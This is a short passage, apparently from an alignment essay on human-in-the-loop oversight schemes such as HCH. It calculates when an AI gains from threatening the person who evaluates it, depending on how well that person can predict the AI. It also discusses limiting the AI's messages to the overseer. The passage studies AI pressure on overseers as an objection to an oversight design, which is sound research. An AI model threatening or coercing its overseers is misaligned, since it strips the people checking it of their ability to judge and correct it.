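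Whether a threat benefits the AI depends on how well the person can predict the AI. Suppose the person gives in if they expect the AI to carry out a threat, that giving in gains the AI 10 points, and that being disposed to carry out threats loses it 1 point. If the person predicts the AI's disposition correctly with probability q, the threat raises the chance that they give in from 1 − q to q, so the AI gains 10(2q − 1) − 1 points. The AI gains 7 points at q = 0.9, breaks even at q = 0.55, and loses a point at q = 0.5, where the person is only guessing. The person at the terminal can simulate the AI and may predict it almost perfectly. Anna, in her kitchen with an hour and an ordinary computer, can hardly predict it at all, so the objection is weak against H alone. It is somewhat stronger against HCH, where a million copies of her might together be able to predict the AI.

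However, a strict rule against input from the AI would prevent Anna from approving or rejecting its plan for the high street, because the plan is itself a message that the AI has chosen. She could answer only questions that other people wrote without the AI's help, such as what a good plan should look like.
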